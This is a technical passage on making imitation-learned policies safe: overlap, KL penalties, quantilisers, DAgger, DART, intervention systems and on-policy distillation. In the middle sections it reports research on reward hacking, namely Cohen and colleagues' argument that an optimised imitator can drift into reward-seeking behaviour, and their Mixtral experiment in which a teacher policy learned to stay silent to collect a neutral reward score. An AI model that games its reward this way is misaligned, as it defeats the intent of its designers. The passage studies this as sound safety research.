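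What a robot does after an alarm matters as much as the alarm. Stopping is usually safe for a robot arm above a table but not for a car in the fast lane. When TIDE raises an alarm, Zheng and colleagues' robot returns to a position it reached after completing part of the task and tries again. In the runs with human interference, this raised average success from 18.3 to 76.7 per cent. With FAIL-Detect's alarm and the same response, success was 67.5 per cent. When the robot used TIDE's alarm but backed up only until the signal returned to normal, success was 20.8 per cent.

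### A release checklist

Before testing, developers should write down where and how people will use the policy, because every result below applies only to some range of conditions. They should also decide in advance how many runs to do and what counts as a failure.

| Item | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on held-out demonstrations, counted by step and by episode | Whether the policy copies the expert in the expert's states | What it does anywhere else |
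| Overlap between the policy's actions and the data | Which of its actions in recorded states lack support | Where those actions lead |
| Runs from new starting conditions | Whether it depends on details of the training scenes | How it handles trouble that begins later |
| Deliberate pushes, which the expert also attempts | Whether it recovers from those disturbances | Whether it recovers from ones nobody tried |
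| Closed-loop simulation | How errors build up, and which conditions cause failures | Effects the simulator leaves out, such as friction or other people's reactions |
| A learned world model, checked against some real runs | Which policies and conditions are worse, including dangerous ones | Exact failure rates, slow errors and reliable details of contact |
| Supervised physical trials | An upper limit on the failure rate, such as 1% after 300 independent runs without a failure | The failure rate in untested conditions |
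| Alarm threshold from successful runs | A limit on false alarms in similar runs | How many failures it will catch |
| Alarm tested on natural and staged failures | The share of those failures it catches, and how early | Whether it will catch new kinds of failure |
| Full rehearsal of the response to an alarm | Whether the system reaches a safe state in time | Whether it will do so when the alarm comes late or not at all |

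## Keeping a policy within the data

Tests and bounds assess a fixed policy. A developer can instead restrict the policy to actions the data support, as BCQ and pessimistic methods do, or change the question to one that can be answered from the data. Statisticians have several ways of changing the question, and each leaves part of the original question unanswered.

### Dropping cases without overlap

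*Trimming* removes people whose chance of treatment was close to zero or one and estimates the effect for everyone else. In *Dealing with limited overlap in estimation of average treatment effects*, Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2009) suggest, as a rule of thumb, dropping anyone whose estimated chance is below 0.1 or above 0.9.

The rule comes from minimising the variance of the estimate. If outcomes are equally noisy for everyone, a group whose chance of treatment is e contributes to the variance in proportion to 1/(e(1 − e)), which is 4 when e is 0.5 and about 101 when e is 0.01. Suppose N people are split evenly between these two groups, and the variance of the outcomes is σ². The estimate for all N people has a variance of about 52.5σ²/N. Using only the half with e = 0.5 gives 4σ²/(N/2), or 8σ²/N, so dropping the other half reduces the variance by a factor of more than six.

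Trimming can remove most of a dataset. *Moving the Goalposts* (2006), an earlier version of the paper, cut a well-known dataset on labour market programmes from 2,675 people to 312, because most of the comparison group were very different from the participants. The estimate for the remaining 312 is far more reliable, but it applies only to people like them.

Doctors can continue their current practice for a patient outside the trimmed group, but a driving policy has no existing practice to follow in a state that no driver entered. The policy can also start inside the well-covered region and leave it a few steps later.

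### Shifting the odds of treatment

Kennedy (2017), in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*, keeps the whole population and makes the change in treatment smaller. Let μ be a patient's chance of treatment in the data. An *incremental intervention* multiplies the odds of treatment, μ/(1 − μ), by a chosen number δ. The new chance is

π = δμ / (δμ + 1 − μ)

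| Chance in the data | With δ = 1.5 | With δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 9.2% |
| 5% | 7.3% | 34.5% |
| 25% | 33.3% | 76.9% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 90.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The new policy never takes an action that had no chance of appearing in the data, so overlap holds automatically. For δ above 1, the importance weight of a single decision also stays between 1/δ and δ.

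*Incremental causal effects* (Bonvini, McClean and colleagues, 2021) recommends the approach especially for sequences of treatments, where ordinary positivity is more likely to fail. Kennedy calculates that a randomised trial with ten yes-or-no treatments would need nearly 12,000 patients for a 99 per cent chance of including every possible sequence. An incremental analysis instead produces a single curve showing the average outcome for each value of δ.

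The weights still multiply over a long episode. If every patient had a 50 per cent chance of treatment at each of 100 decisions, an intervention with δ = 1.5 would reduce the effective sample size of a large dataset to about 2 per cent of its patients.

Kennedy describes the resulting effects as more descriptive than prescriptive. The curve shows what would happen if doctors treated everyone a little more or less readily, but it doesn't identify which patients they should treat.

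Zhao, Chambaz and colleagues (*Positivity-free Policy Learning with Observational Data*, 2023) address this by letting δ vary from person to person and searching for the values that give the best average outcome. They tested the method on simulated samples of 1,000 people, about half of whom had only a 0.5 to 7 per cent chance of treatment, and required the learned policies to treat two groups at nearly equal rates. Two of the method's three versions found better policies than three standard methods did, and the third gave erratic results.

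The method covers one decision between two treatments. It can also bring back practical violations of positivity when δ is large. For example, raising someone's chance of treatment from 0.5 per cent to 50 per cent means multiplying their odds by a δ of 199, and anyone with that chance who was treated then has an importance weight of 100.

### Why tilting cannot improve on a deterministic expert

If μ is 0, δμ is 0 for every finite δ, and if μ is 1, the formula gives 1. In the three-position car example, the expert always steers straight in the centre, so every tilted policy does too. At the edge, μ is undefined, so the tilted policy is too.

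Raising δ without limit gives a rule that treats everyone who had any chance of treatment. Statisticians call a rule *realistic* if it chooses only options the data support. Nordland and Holst's *Policy Learning with the polle package* (2022) describes software that considers only realistic policies when overlap is poor. If the expert is deterministic, the expert's own policy is the only one that is realistic and the only one that is batch-constrained.

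An analyst who estimates μ with a neural network may not notice this. The cloned driver's network gives turns a probability of 1 per cent in the centre, although the expert never turned there. Tilting towards turns with δ = 1.5 raises that probability to about 1.5 per cent.

### Penalties for leaving a base policy

Developers of language models use a similar method. They start from a *base policy* b, usually one trained by imitation, and subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from it. The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. Over whole episodes τ, it is

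KL(π‖b) = Σ_τ P_π(τ) × log(P_π(τ)/P_b(τ))

With natural logarithms, its unit is the *nat*. As with importance weights, only the differences between the policies' actions count.

For a single choice where the penalty is β times the divergence, the best policy is

π(a) = b(a) × exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives this result for β = 1. With two actions, the penalty multiplies the odds of the better one by exp(reward difference/β), which is an incremental intervention with δ set by the rewards. *Nonparametric Estimation of Conditional Incremental Effects* (2022) likewise describes incremental effects as an exponential tilt. An action with zero probability under the base policy again keeps zero probability.

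A limit on the divergence also limits how much any event's probability can change. By Pinsker's inequality,

|P_π(event) − P_b(event)| ≤ √(KL(π‖b)/2)

If the KL divergence over a whole episode is at most 0.02 nats, then by Pinsker's inequality no event's probability can change by more than 0.1. The limit has to cover the whole episode because an average of 0.02 nats per step over 100 steps adds up to 2 nats, and the inequality then allows a probability to change by 1, which is no restriction.

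Pinsker's inequality is loose for rare events. If the base policy crashes in 0.1 per cent of episodes, a direct calculation shows that a policy within 0.02 nats of it can crash in at most about 1.2 per cent. But the same limit also restricts improvement, since the policy's success rate can exceed the base policy's by at most 10 percentage points.

Limiting the change in action probabilities directly would be less safe than limiting the KL divergence. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that under such a direct limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the reward. With a limit of 0.1, a policy could, in 10 per cent of cases, take an action that the base policy would never take. Any finite KL limit prevents this, because the policy's KL divergence from the base policy would be infinite.

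### Quantilisation

In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a different compromise between imitation and optimisation. A *quantiliser* ranks the base policy's possible actions by estimated reward and samples one at random from the best fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. Taylor's main guarantee, given in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), is that the expected cost of using a quantiliser is at most 1/q times that of using the base policy.

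This follows because no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely:

expected cost = Σ_a π(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ_a b(a) × c(a)

Here c(a) is any non-negative cost. If the base policy's expected cost is 0.002 and q is 0.1, the quantiliser's expected cost is at most 0.002 / 0.1 = 0.02. This bound holds even if the designer doesn't know in advance what the cost consists of.

When a task takes several steps, the quantiliser has to choose among plans for the whole episode. If it quantilised each step separately with q = 0.1, the maximum factor by which it could raise an outcome's probability above the base distribution would be 10 after one step, 100 after two and 10¹⁰⁰ after a hundred. MIRI lists repeated games among the cases where ordinary quantilisers behave poorly.

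The guarantee can also fail when unmeasured benefits in some demonstrations offset unmeasured harms in others. Suppose half of the demonstrations contain an unmeasured harm of 1,000 and the other half an unmeasured benefit of 1,000, so the average is zero. If the harmful half has the higher estimated reward, a quantiliser with q = 0.5 selects only harmful demonstrations. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that when the unmeasured part of the reward has no upper or lower limit, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

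Carey also tested quantilisers that cloned only the demonstrations with the highest proxy reward. In three simulated tasks, they all earned more true reward than a reinforcement learner that maximised the proxy. In Hopper, cloning the best 1 per cent did substantially better than cloning all the demonstrations, but in Mountain Car and Video Pinball the quantilisers did somewhat worse than cloning them all. The theory gives a guarantee only for Video Pinball, so the results don't follow it closely. One difficulty is that selection discards data. Keeping the best tenth of the 380 Video Pinball demonstrations leaves 38.

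### When the base policy is guessing

All these guarantees are relative to the base policy, which is usually a network fitted to the expert's recordings. If the network mispredicts what the expert would do, a policy can stay close to the network and still do things the expert never would.

For the cloned driver in the centre, the divergence from the expert to the clone is −log 0.99, or about 0.01 nats per step. Training with the log loss makes this quantity small. The divergence from the clone to the expert is infinite, because the clone sometimes turns and the expert never does. A new policy identical to the clone therefore has zero divergence from the clone, its base policy, but infinite divergence from the expert. Cohen and colleagues use the same kind of example to show that a policy can be close to an imitator without being close to the person being imitated.

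Optimisation can exploit such errors. If turning had the highest estimated reward, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 that chose a single steering action could turn every time.

Developers can reduce the problem by testing the base policy. By the formula for supervised trials, 1,500 independent runs without a failure put an upper limit of about 0.2 per cent on its failure rate. A quantiliser over whole episodes with q = 0.1 would then fail at most 2 per cent of the time. These limits hold only in the conditions tested, so the policy can still guess badly in a new situation.

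### An argument about ideal imitators

Cohen and colleagues argue that a perfectly rational imitator would have the same weakness. Their imitator considers every computable hypothesis about how the demonstrator behaves and gives shorter programs a higher prior probability. They are concerned with proxy rewards, where coming close to the maximum may require doing something harmful.

Let E be an event that has never happened. For every hypothesis about the demonstrator, there is another that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts actions that earn nearly the maximum reward. If each hypothesis is a program and the second is Δ bits longer, its prior probability is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the first. Recordings of the demonstrator can't change this ratio, because the two programs agree about everything before E.

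When E happens, the imitator therefore still assigns reward-seeking behaviour a probability of at least 2^(−Δ). A reinforcement learner can adopt that behaviour for a one-off penalty of at most Δ × log 2 nats, however long the behaviour continues. If Δ were 20, the penalty would be about 14 nats. Δ is small when the event and the reward are simple to describe, and the demonstrator's good character does not affect it.

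More recordings help only a little. They make some simple events familiar, but others remain. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows extraordinarily slowly as recordings accumulate.

They tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained to predict text. A policy trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's side of a conversation, and the original model wrote the student's. The more positive the student's replies were, the more reward the policy received. The policy had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per 256-token episode, with the original model as the base policy.

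With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to write nothing. The student then wrote nothing too, which the reward model scored as neutral, at 0.5. The teacher used most of this limit in the first few turns. After that, staying silent used few nats, because the original model predicted that a silent conversation would stay silent. In longer episodes with the same total limit, the share of empty replies stayed the same or rose. Another language model compared transcripts and rated the original model's teacher better than the 20-nat one in 88.7 per cent of cases.

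Cohen and colleagues estimate that a 10-nat budget corresponds to behaviour with roughly a 1 in 22,000 chance of occurring. They doubt that as many as 1 in 22,000 real conversations contain a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence, so the policy was probably further from real people than from the model. This is a guess about the training data.

The experiment supports the claim that an optimiser can push an imitator into simple behaviour that few demonstrators would show. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not confirm that the most rewarding behaviour is generally simple. Mixtral is also not an ideal Bayesian imitator, and the budgets were 500 to 1,000 times larger than the 0.02 nats in the example above. A budget that small would have kept silence rare but left little room to improve on the base policy.

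### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious base policy. It keeps every hypothesis that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability any of them assigns to it. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the chance the imitator asks for help.

At the edge of the road, one plausible hypothesis might be that the expert would steer left, and another that the expert would steer right. The lowest probability of each action across these hypotheses is then zero, so the imitator always asks the expert. In the centre, if all the plausible hypotheses agree that the expert would steer straight, the imitator acts without asking.

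If the true description of the demonstrator is among the hypotheses kept, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does, so a policy within 0.02 nats of the imitator is also within 0.02 nats of the demonstrator. A designer can make the chance of discarding the true hypothesis as small as desired by keeping enough hypotheses. The imitator's requests for help also become rare in the long run, because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities over all time is finite.

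Nobody can run this imitator exactly, because it would have to consider too many hypotheses, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical version to test. They suggest that several separately trained networks might approximate it, but hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic. For example, an imitator built from Ahmed and Begum's five copies of a policy would often not have asked for help, because the copies tended to make the same mistakes.

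### Handing over control

A policy can also decline to act when its state or preferred action is poorly supported by the data, for example after an alarm. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that a system that never acts on its predictions could be safe but would have no practical use. The developer therefore has to decide how much uncertainty to accept before the policy hands control to a person or a simple controller.

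A car on the road can't avoid acting, because keeping the wheel still is also an action. In the three-position example, a fallback controller that steers straight at the edge keeps the car out of the ditch in both worlds. If a person who knows the safe turn takes over after five steps, a drive that starts at the edge earns 94, compared with an average of 49.5 for a coin toss. If nobody takes over, the car stays at the edge and earns nothing.

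Turning immediately yields at most 99, so it is better than waiting five steps for help only if the policy is more than 95 per cent likely to be right. In an unfamiliar state, the policy's estimate of that likelihood is also an extrapolation, so a confident policy may fail to hand over when it should.

The fallback works here because steering straight is safe when the car is at the edge. The expert's recordings don't show this, so the evidence has to come from another source. On a crumbling verge, steering straight might be as bad as the wrong turn. A fallback therefore needs evidence that it is safe in the unfamiliar states where it will take control, including those the car reaches before the handover is complete.

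Constraining the policy's actions doesn't remove the need for a fallback, because a gust of wind can still push the car to the edge, where the base policy's actions are guesses. Suppose gusts do this in 10 per cent of drives, and the base policy then steers into the ditch half the time. The base policy's failure rate is then at least 5 per cent instead of 0.2 per cent. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 could fail in half of all drives without violating its guarantee.

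## Collecting data beyond the expert's path

Restrictions and fallbacks limit the damage a policy can do in unfamiliar states, but learning how to act there takes data from those states. The expert avoids them, so collecting that data requires another way to reach them, such as through the learner's own mistakes, random noise or a deliberately bad starting position.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues use the learner's mistakes. Their 2011 algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works as follows:

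1. Record the expert and train a policy on the recordings.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action to take in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
5. Repeat from step 2 several times, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

In the basic version, after the first round the expert only labels states and never takes control. The policy keeps acting after a mistake, so the data include the states that the mistake leads to.

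The guarantee builds on the earlier bound μHε′, where μ limits the cost of one mistake and ε′ is the policy's error rate on the states it visits itself. DAgger measures ε′ in every round. Let ε_N be the lowest error rate that any single policy in the class achieves on the states from all N rounds together. Retraining on all the data makes the average error rate of the successive policies, each on its own states, approach ε_N. At least one of them is as good as the average, so for that policy

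expected loss ≤ μHε_N + a constant

The proof assumes a well-behaved training loss, plenty of data in each round, and a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to μH.

If a single mistake can lose the episode, the bound is no longer linear in H, and in the worst case querying the expert works no better than training on recorded demonstrations. The term ε_N can also be large, because one policy has to match the expert both on the normal path and in all the unusual states that early policies reached.

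In the original DAgger experiments, a person supplied steering labels for the racing game *Super Tux Kart*, on a track that the kart could fall off at any point. The policy was a linear function of a small image. More laps by the human driver did not reduce falls, because the laps were nearly all alike. DAgger added one lap of about 1,000 labelled images per round. With it, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15.

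In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so cloned policies often got stuck against one. DAgger's policies also got stuck during training, but the expert labeled those states with the actions it would take, and the policies learned to get out.

### One label at the edge

In the three-position car example, suppose DAgger starts from the cloned driver. About 63 per cent of its 100-step drives reach the edge, so five drives have a 99 per cent chance of reaching it at least once. The expert then labels the edge "left" or "right". If the expert knows the safe turn, this one label shows whether the car is in world A or world B, which no number of ordinary recordings could do. If the driver's old rule at the edge was wrong, learning from the label raises the driver's expected total from 63.4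 to 99.0.

Trying a turn at the edge would also show which world the car is in, but a random turn would put the car in the ditch half the time. The expert's label avoids that risk but relies on the expert's judgement about a place the expert has never been.

DAgger collects expert labels only for states that the policy reaches during training. A perfect clone would never turn, so the expert would never label states at the edge, and the policy would still have no labels for the states it reached after the first gust of wind.

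### Noise while the expert acts

Running a half-trained policy can be dangerous. If the cloned driver's rule at the edge is wrong, about 63 per cent of its drives end in the ditch in the first round of DAgger. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) add in *DART* that people find labelling actions tedious and difficult while the robot is in control. A driver normally turns the wheel, sees the effect and adjusts, but a person labelling somebody else's drive doesn't get this feedback.

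DART leaves the expert in control and adds random noise to the expert's actions before the robot carries them out. The noise pushes the robot off course, and the expert brings it back. The recording pairs each state with the action the expert intended. To make the noise resemble the policy's own errors, DART measures how the current policy's actions differ from the expert's on held-out demonstrations, then scales the noise to the size of error expected from the final policy.

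Adding noise to the expert's actions also restores overlap. Suppose the noise replaces the car expert's steering with each of the other two actions 1 per cent of the time. Every action then has a positive probability in every state the car can reach, which removes the structural violation and raises the expected importance weight for the cloned driver from 0.366 to 1. If the expert knows the safe turn, these drives are also much safer than DAgger's. The car reaches the edge about twice per drive, and the noise makes it turn the wrong way there 1 per cent of the time, so about 2 per cent of drives end in the ditch.

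Laskey and colleagues found a similar difference when training a simulated humanoid to walk. During data collection, DART's noise lowered the expert's reward by 5 per cent, while the policies that DAgger ran received over 80 per cent less reward than the expert. The two methods' final policies performed about equally well.

In another experiment, four people taught a real robot to push objects aside and reach a mustard bottle in a cupboard. With 40 demonstrations per method, ordinary cloning succeeded 49 per cent of the time and DART 79 per cent. Doubling the target size of the noise reduced DART's success to 72 per cent, perhaps because the people found the robot harder to control.

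DART assumes that each state has one right action. *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (Oh, Sasaki and colleagues, 2021) extends DART's approach to tasks where a state can have several right actions, such as sweeping two boxes off a table in either order.

### Staged and synthetic recoveries

Noise mostly produces states near the expert's path. To get data from further away, developers can put the expert in a bad situation, such as in a car parked half on the verge, and record how the expert recovers. This doesn't require running a poor policy, but someone has to think of the situations.

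Developers can also create synthetic recoveries, as the Waymo researchers did when they shifted recorded cars sideways and drew a smooth path back. The labels then come from an engineer's rule instead of the expert. In the three-position example, an engineer who moves a recorded car to the edge has to decide whether to label it "left" or "right", so the synthetic data reflect only what the engineer already knew.

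Recorded recoveries can also teach a policy to make the mistakes that precede them. If a driver steers onto the verge to demonstrate coming back, a policy trained on the whole recording also learns to steer onto the verge. The training data should therefore leave out the actions that led to the bad state.

| Method | In control during collection | Source of the labels | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
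| DAgger | The learner | The expert, asked about each state | Danger, and labels from a person who isn't in control |
| Noise (DART) | The expert, with disturbances | The expert's intended actions | Stays near the expert's path |
| Staged recoveries | The expert | The expert's actions | Covers only situations somebody thought of |
| Synthetic corrections | Nobody | A rule written by an engineer | Wrong if the rule is wrong |
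| Interventions | The learner, then a person | The person's actions after taking over | Somebody or something has to notice the problem |

### Interventions during operation

When a robot gets into trouble, a person can take over and correct it directly, which avoids the problem of having to label the right actions without controlling the robot. But if people have to watch for trouble, each robot needs its own supervisor.

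*ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) uses an alarm to call a person for help. The alarm goes off when the policy's internal features during a run are too far from those in even the closest demonstration. The robot then moves back to a position it held before the trouble began. The person restores the scene and takes over, and the recording is added to the training data.

They tested the system on four real tasks, including hanging up a mug and folding a towel, starting from 50 demonstrations of each. Over three rounds of 60 runs per task, with retraining between rounds, average success rose by 25.9 percentage points, more than four times the gain from Sirius, an earlier method that requires a person to watch every run. The intervention rate fell by 23.3 points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius, although ARMADA needed more help than Sirius in the first round. The alarm wasn't the only cause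 of the gains, which were noticeably smaller when the robot didn't move back before the person took over.

With ARMADA, people no longer have to watch the robots constantly, but they still have to give the first demonstrations, take over after alarms and put objects back by hand. The system collected more than twice as much intervention data in 20 minutes with three robots folding towels in parallel as with one. Some failures remained after retraining because the policy misjudged a mug's rotation from the camera images, and demonstrations of better movements may not fix that.

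When the expert takes over also affects how much the policy learns. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed takeover times in a simulated drawer task, training on the same number of expert actions for each. Policies trained on immediate takeovers succeeded 42 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for those trained on takeovers at step 80. An early takeover uses up expert actions on things the policy can already do. If the expert waits too long, much of the recording shows the expert undoing mistakes.

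TimelyDAgger triggers a request for expert help when the policy's internal features move too far from those in the demonstrations, and it adjusts the threshold after each intervention. If the expert begins by reversing the robot's last movement, the method lowers the threshold so that the next request comes earlier. If the expert does what the policy would have done, the method raises the threshold. TimelyDAgger had the best final success rate in 13 of 15 combinations of simulated task and model.

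| Source of the expert data | Average success after retraining |
|---|---|
| Full expert demonstrations | 49% |
| Takeover after a failure | 47% |
| Takeover when another monitor (Diff-DAgger) raises an alarm | 52% |
| TimelyDAgger | 70% |

Data from the learner's own states are therefore not necessarily better than full demonstrations in the new conditions. The simulated expert could take over instantly and finish the task from any state, which favors interventions in the comparison. The comparison counts expert actions but not the effort of standing by to intervene. TimelyDAgger also did best in a real cable-insertion test, but Zhao and colleagues report selected sequences of 30 trials, which are weaker evidence than results from all trials.

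### When a change to the policy is enough

In *Action Chunking and Data Augmentation Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2026) worked out when compounding errors in continuous actions require new data and when *action chunking* is enough. A chunked policy plans several actions and carries them out without reacting to the states in between.

Suppose a system left alone halves any deviation x at every step, and a learned policy overcorrects by adding −1.7x. The next deviation is 0.5x − 1.7x = −1.2x. If the policy reacts this way at every step, the deviation grows in size by 20 per cent each time.

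Now suppose the policy commits to four actions before it reacts again. The first is meant to remove the deviation, so the other three are zero. The deviation is −1.2x after the first action, and the system then halves it at each step, to −0.6x, −0.3x and −0.15x.

This works only if the system is stable without control, so that the effects of a wrong action fade by themselves. The learned plan must also be stable in the model of the system it implicitly assumes, but that model need not be accurate. Under these conditions, Zhang and colleagues prove that with long enough chunks, the policy's total deviation from the expert's path is at most a constant times its error on the expert's states, regardless of the horizon. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe the system. The robot has to carry out the whole chunk, because a policy that plans ahead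 but replans after every action lacks this guarantee.

Action chunks can make errors worse in a system that doubles deviations at every step. If the first action in a chunk cuts the deviation to a tenth of its original size and the policy then does nothing, the deviation is 0.8 times its original size after the fourth step and 1.6 times after the fifth. In unstable systems, no method can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case if it learns only from expert data, so Zhang and colleagues change how the data is collected. They record half of the demonstrations normally. In the other half, they add random noise to the executed actions and use the expert's intended actions as labels.

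This works only if the expert's policy keeps the system stable and both the policy and the system respond smoothly. The total deviation is then at most of order H times the learned policy's error on the mixed data. Simple noise is enough because it enters the system through the actions, as the learned policy's errors do, so it explores most thoroughly the directions in which those errors have the largest effect. The normal recordings matter because noise can shift the path, and a policy trained only on noisy runs may keep an error that more data won't remove. Unlike DAgger, the method collects all its data at once and never runs the learner.

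Their experiments support the distinction. Robot arms often count as stable because a low-level controller moves the arm to whatever position the policy outputs. In a simulated tool-hanging task with such a controller, executing slightly longer chunks of actions greatly increased success, while predicting further ahead made less difference. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task with no such controller, chunking ruined performance. Adding noise to the HalfCheetah demonstrations made cloning perform about as well as DAgger and DART, as long as the labels were the actions the expert intended, without the noise. Laskey and colleagues had found that untuned noise worked badly, possibly because their noise was too large.

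Action chunking changes the policy but adds no information about unseen states. At the edge of the road, a chunked policy still has no data on whether to steer left or right, and it follows whichever direction it picks for several steps.

### Language models that learn from their own text

In one of DAgger's first tests, a program read handwritten words letter by letter, using its previous guess as a clue to the next letter. Training it with its own guesses as clues, instead of the correct previous letters, raised its accuracy from 83.6 to 85.5 per cent.

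*On-policy distillation* uses the same idea to reduce exposure bias in language models. A student model writes a response, and a stronger teacher model calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token, given the student's text so far. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes training software, gives the signal for each token as

log π_student(token | text so far) − log π_teacher(token | text so far)

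Training lowers the average of this signal. Suppose the student writes "7 × 8 = 54", where the student gives 54 a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01. The signal is log(0.5/0.01), or about 3.9, so training makes that answer less likely. The teacher then scores the next words with the mistake still in the text. If the student then writes "let me check that", and the teacher gives those words a higher probability than the student did, training makes such corrections more likely.

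The teacher would rarely have made the mistake itself, so its scores after a strange error may also be extrapolations. Another weakness of the usual method is that it treats each token separately and ignores how a token affects the text that follows, which *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) calls myopic.

The method suits language models because the teacher is a model that doesn't get tired, and a bad paragraph does little harm during training. The teacher also gives feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning often gives one score for a whole response. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), the developers of Qwen3 got better results than with reinforcement learning while using about a tenth of the GPU hours. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* reports matching reinforcement learning on reasoning tests at a fraction of the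 cost. These savings require an existing good teacher.

For agents that work over many turns, the expert can take over from the student instead of scoring its work. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, studied agents that fix software bugs in up to 80 turns. They found that students trained by behavioral cloning drifted further from the expert as a task went on. To collect corrections, they let the student start each task and switched to the expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at a random turn. They kept only runs whose final code passed the tests, and trained the student only on the expert's turns.

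| Extra training data for a 32-billion-parameter student | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full expert runs | 36.0% |
| 2,000 full expert runs and 961 corrections | 40.0% |
| Corrections, without removing repetitive runs | 36.4% |
| Corrections, with training on the student's turns as well | 31.8% |

The gain from corrections is about 20 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so some of it could be chance. Training on the student's turns removed almost all of the benefit, even though every run ended in success. This fits the warning that training on a recovery can also teach the mistake before it, but the same change made no difference to a smaller, 7-billion-parameter student.

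Corrections also go out of date as the student improves and stops making the same mistakes. Lauffer and colleagues suggest collecting them in several rounds, and *LLM4Cov* (2026) trains its agents in stages for this reason.

### Choosing what to collect

Overlap measurements can show where to use an expert's limited time. ARMADA and TimelyDAgger do this during operation by requesting help when the policy is far from the demonstrations. Before a policy runs, the developer can ask the expert to demonstrate cases where the policy's actions lack support in the existing demonstrations.

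If the gap is a practical violation, deliberately seeking out the rare cases will fill it sooner than ordinary recording. A structural violation requires a different procedure, such as adding noise to the expert's actions or starting demonstrations from staged states. When the developer adds noise, recording both the intended and the executed action is useful, because the intended action is the training label and the executed action, with its known probability, allows importance weighting later.

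The bounds on a policy's value can help rank the gaps in the data. Suppose outcomes lie between 0 and 1. A policy drives onto gravel in 5 per cent of runs, where the unknown outcome can vary by at most 0.1, and meets a blocked lane in 1 per cent, where it can vary over the full range. The gravel widens the bounds by 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 and the blocked lane widens them by 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, so the blocked lane should come first although it is rarer. This ranking agrees with the advice of Park and colleagues to favour coverage around states that a good policy is likely to visit, but it also accounts for how much could go wrong there.

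The developer has to repeat the measurements after each round of training, because the new policy visits different states.
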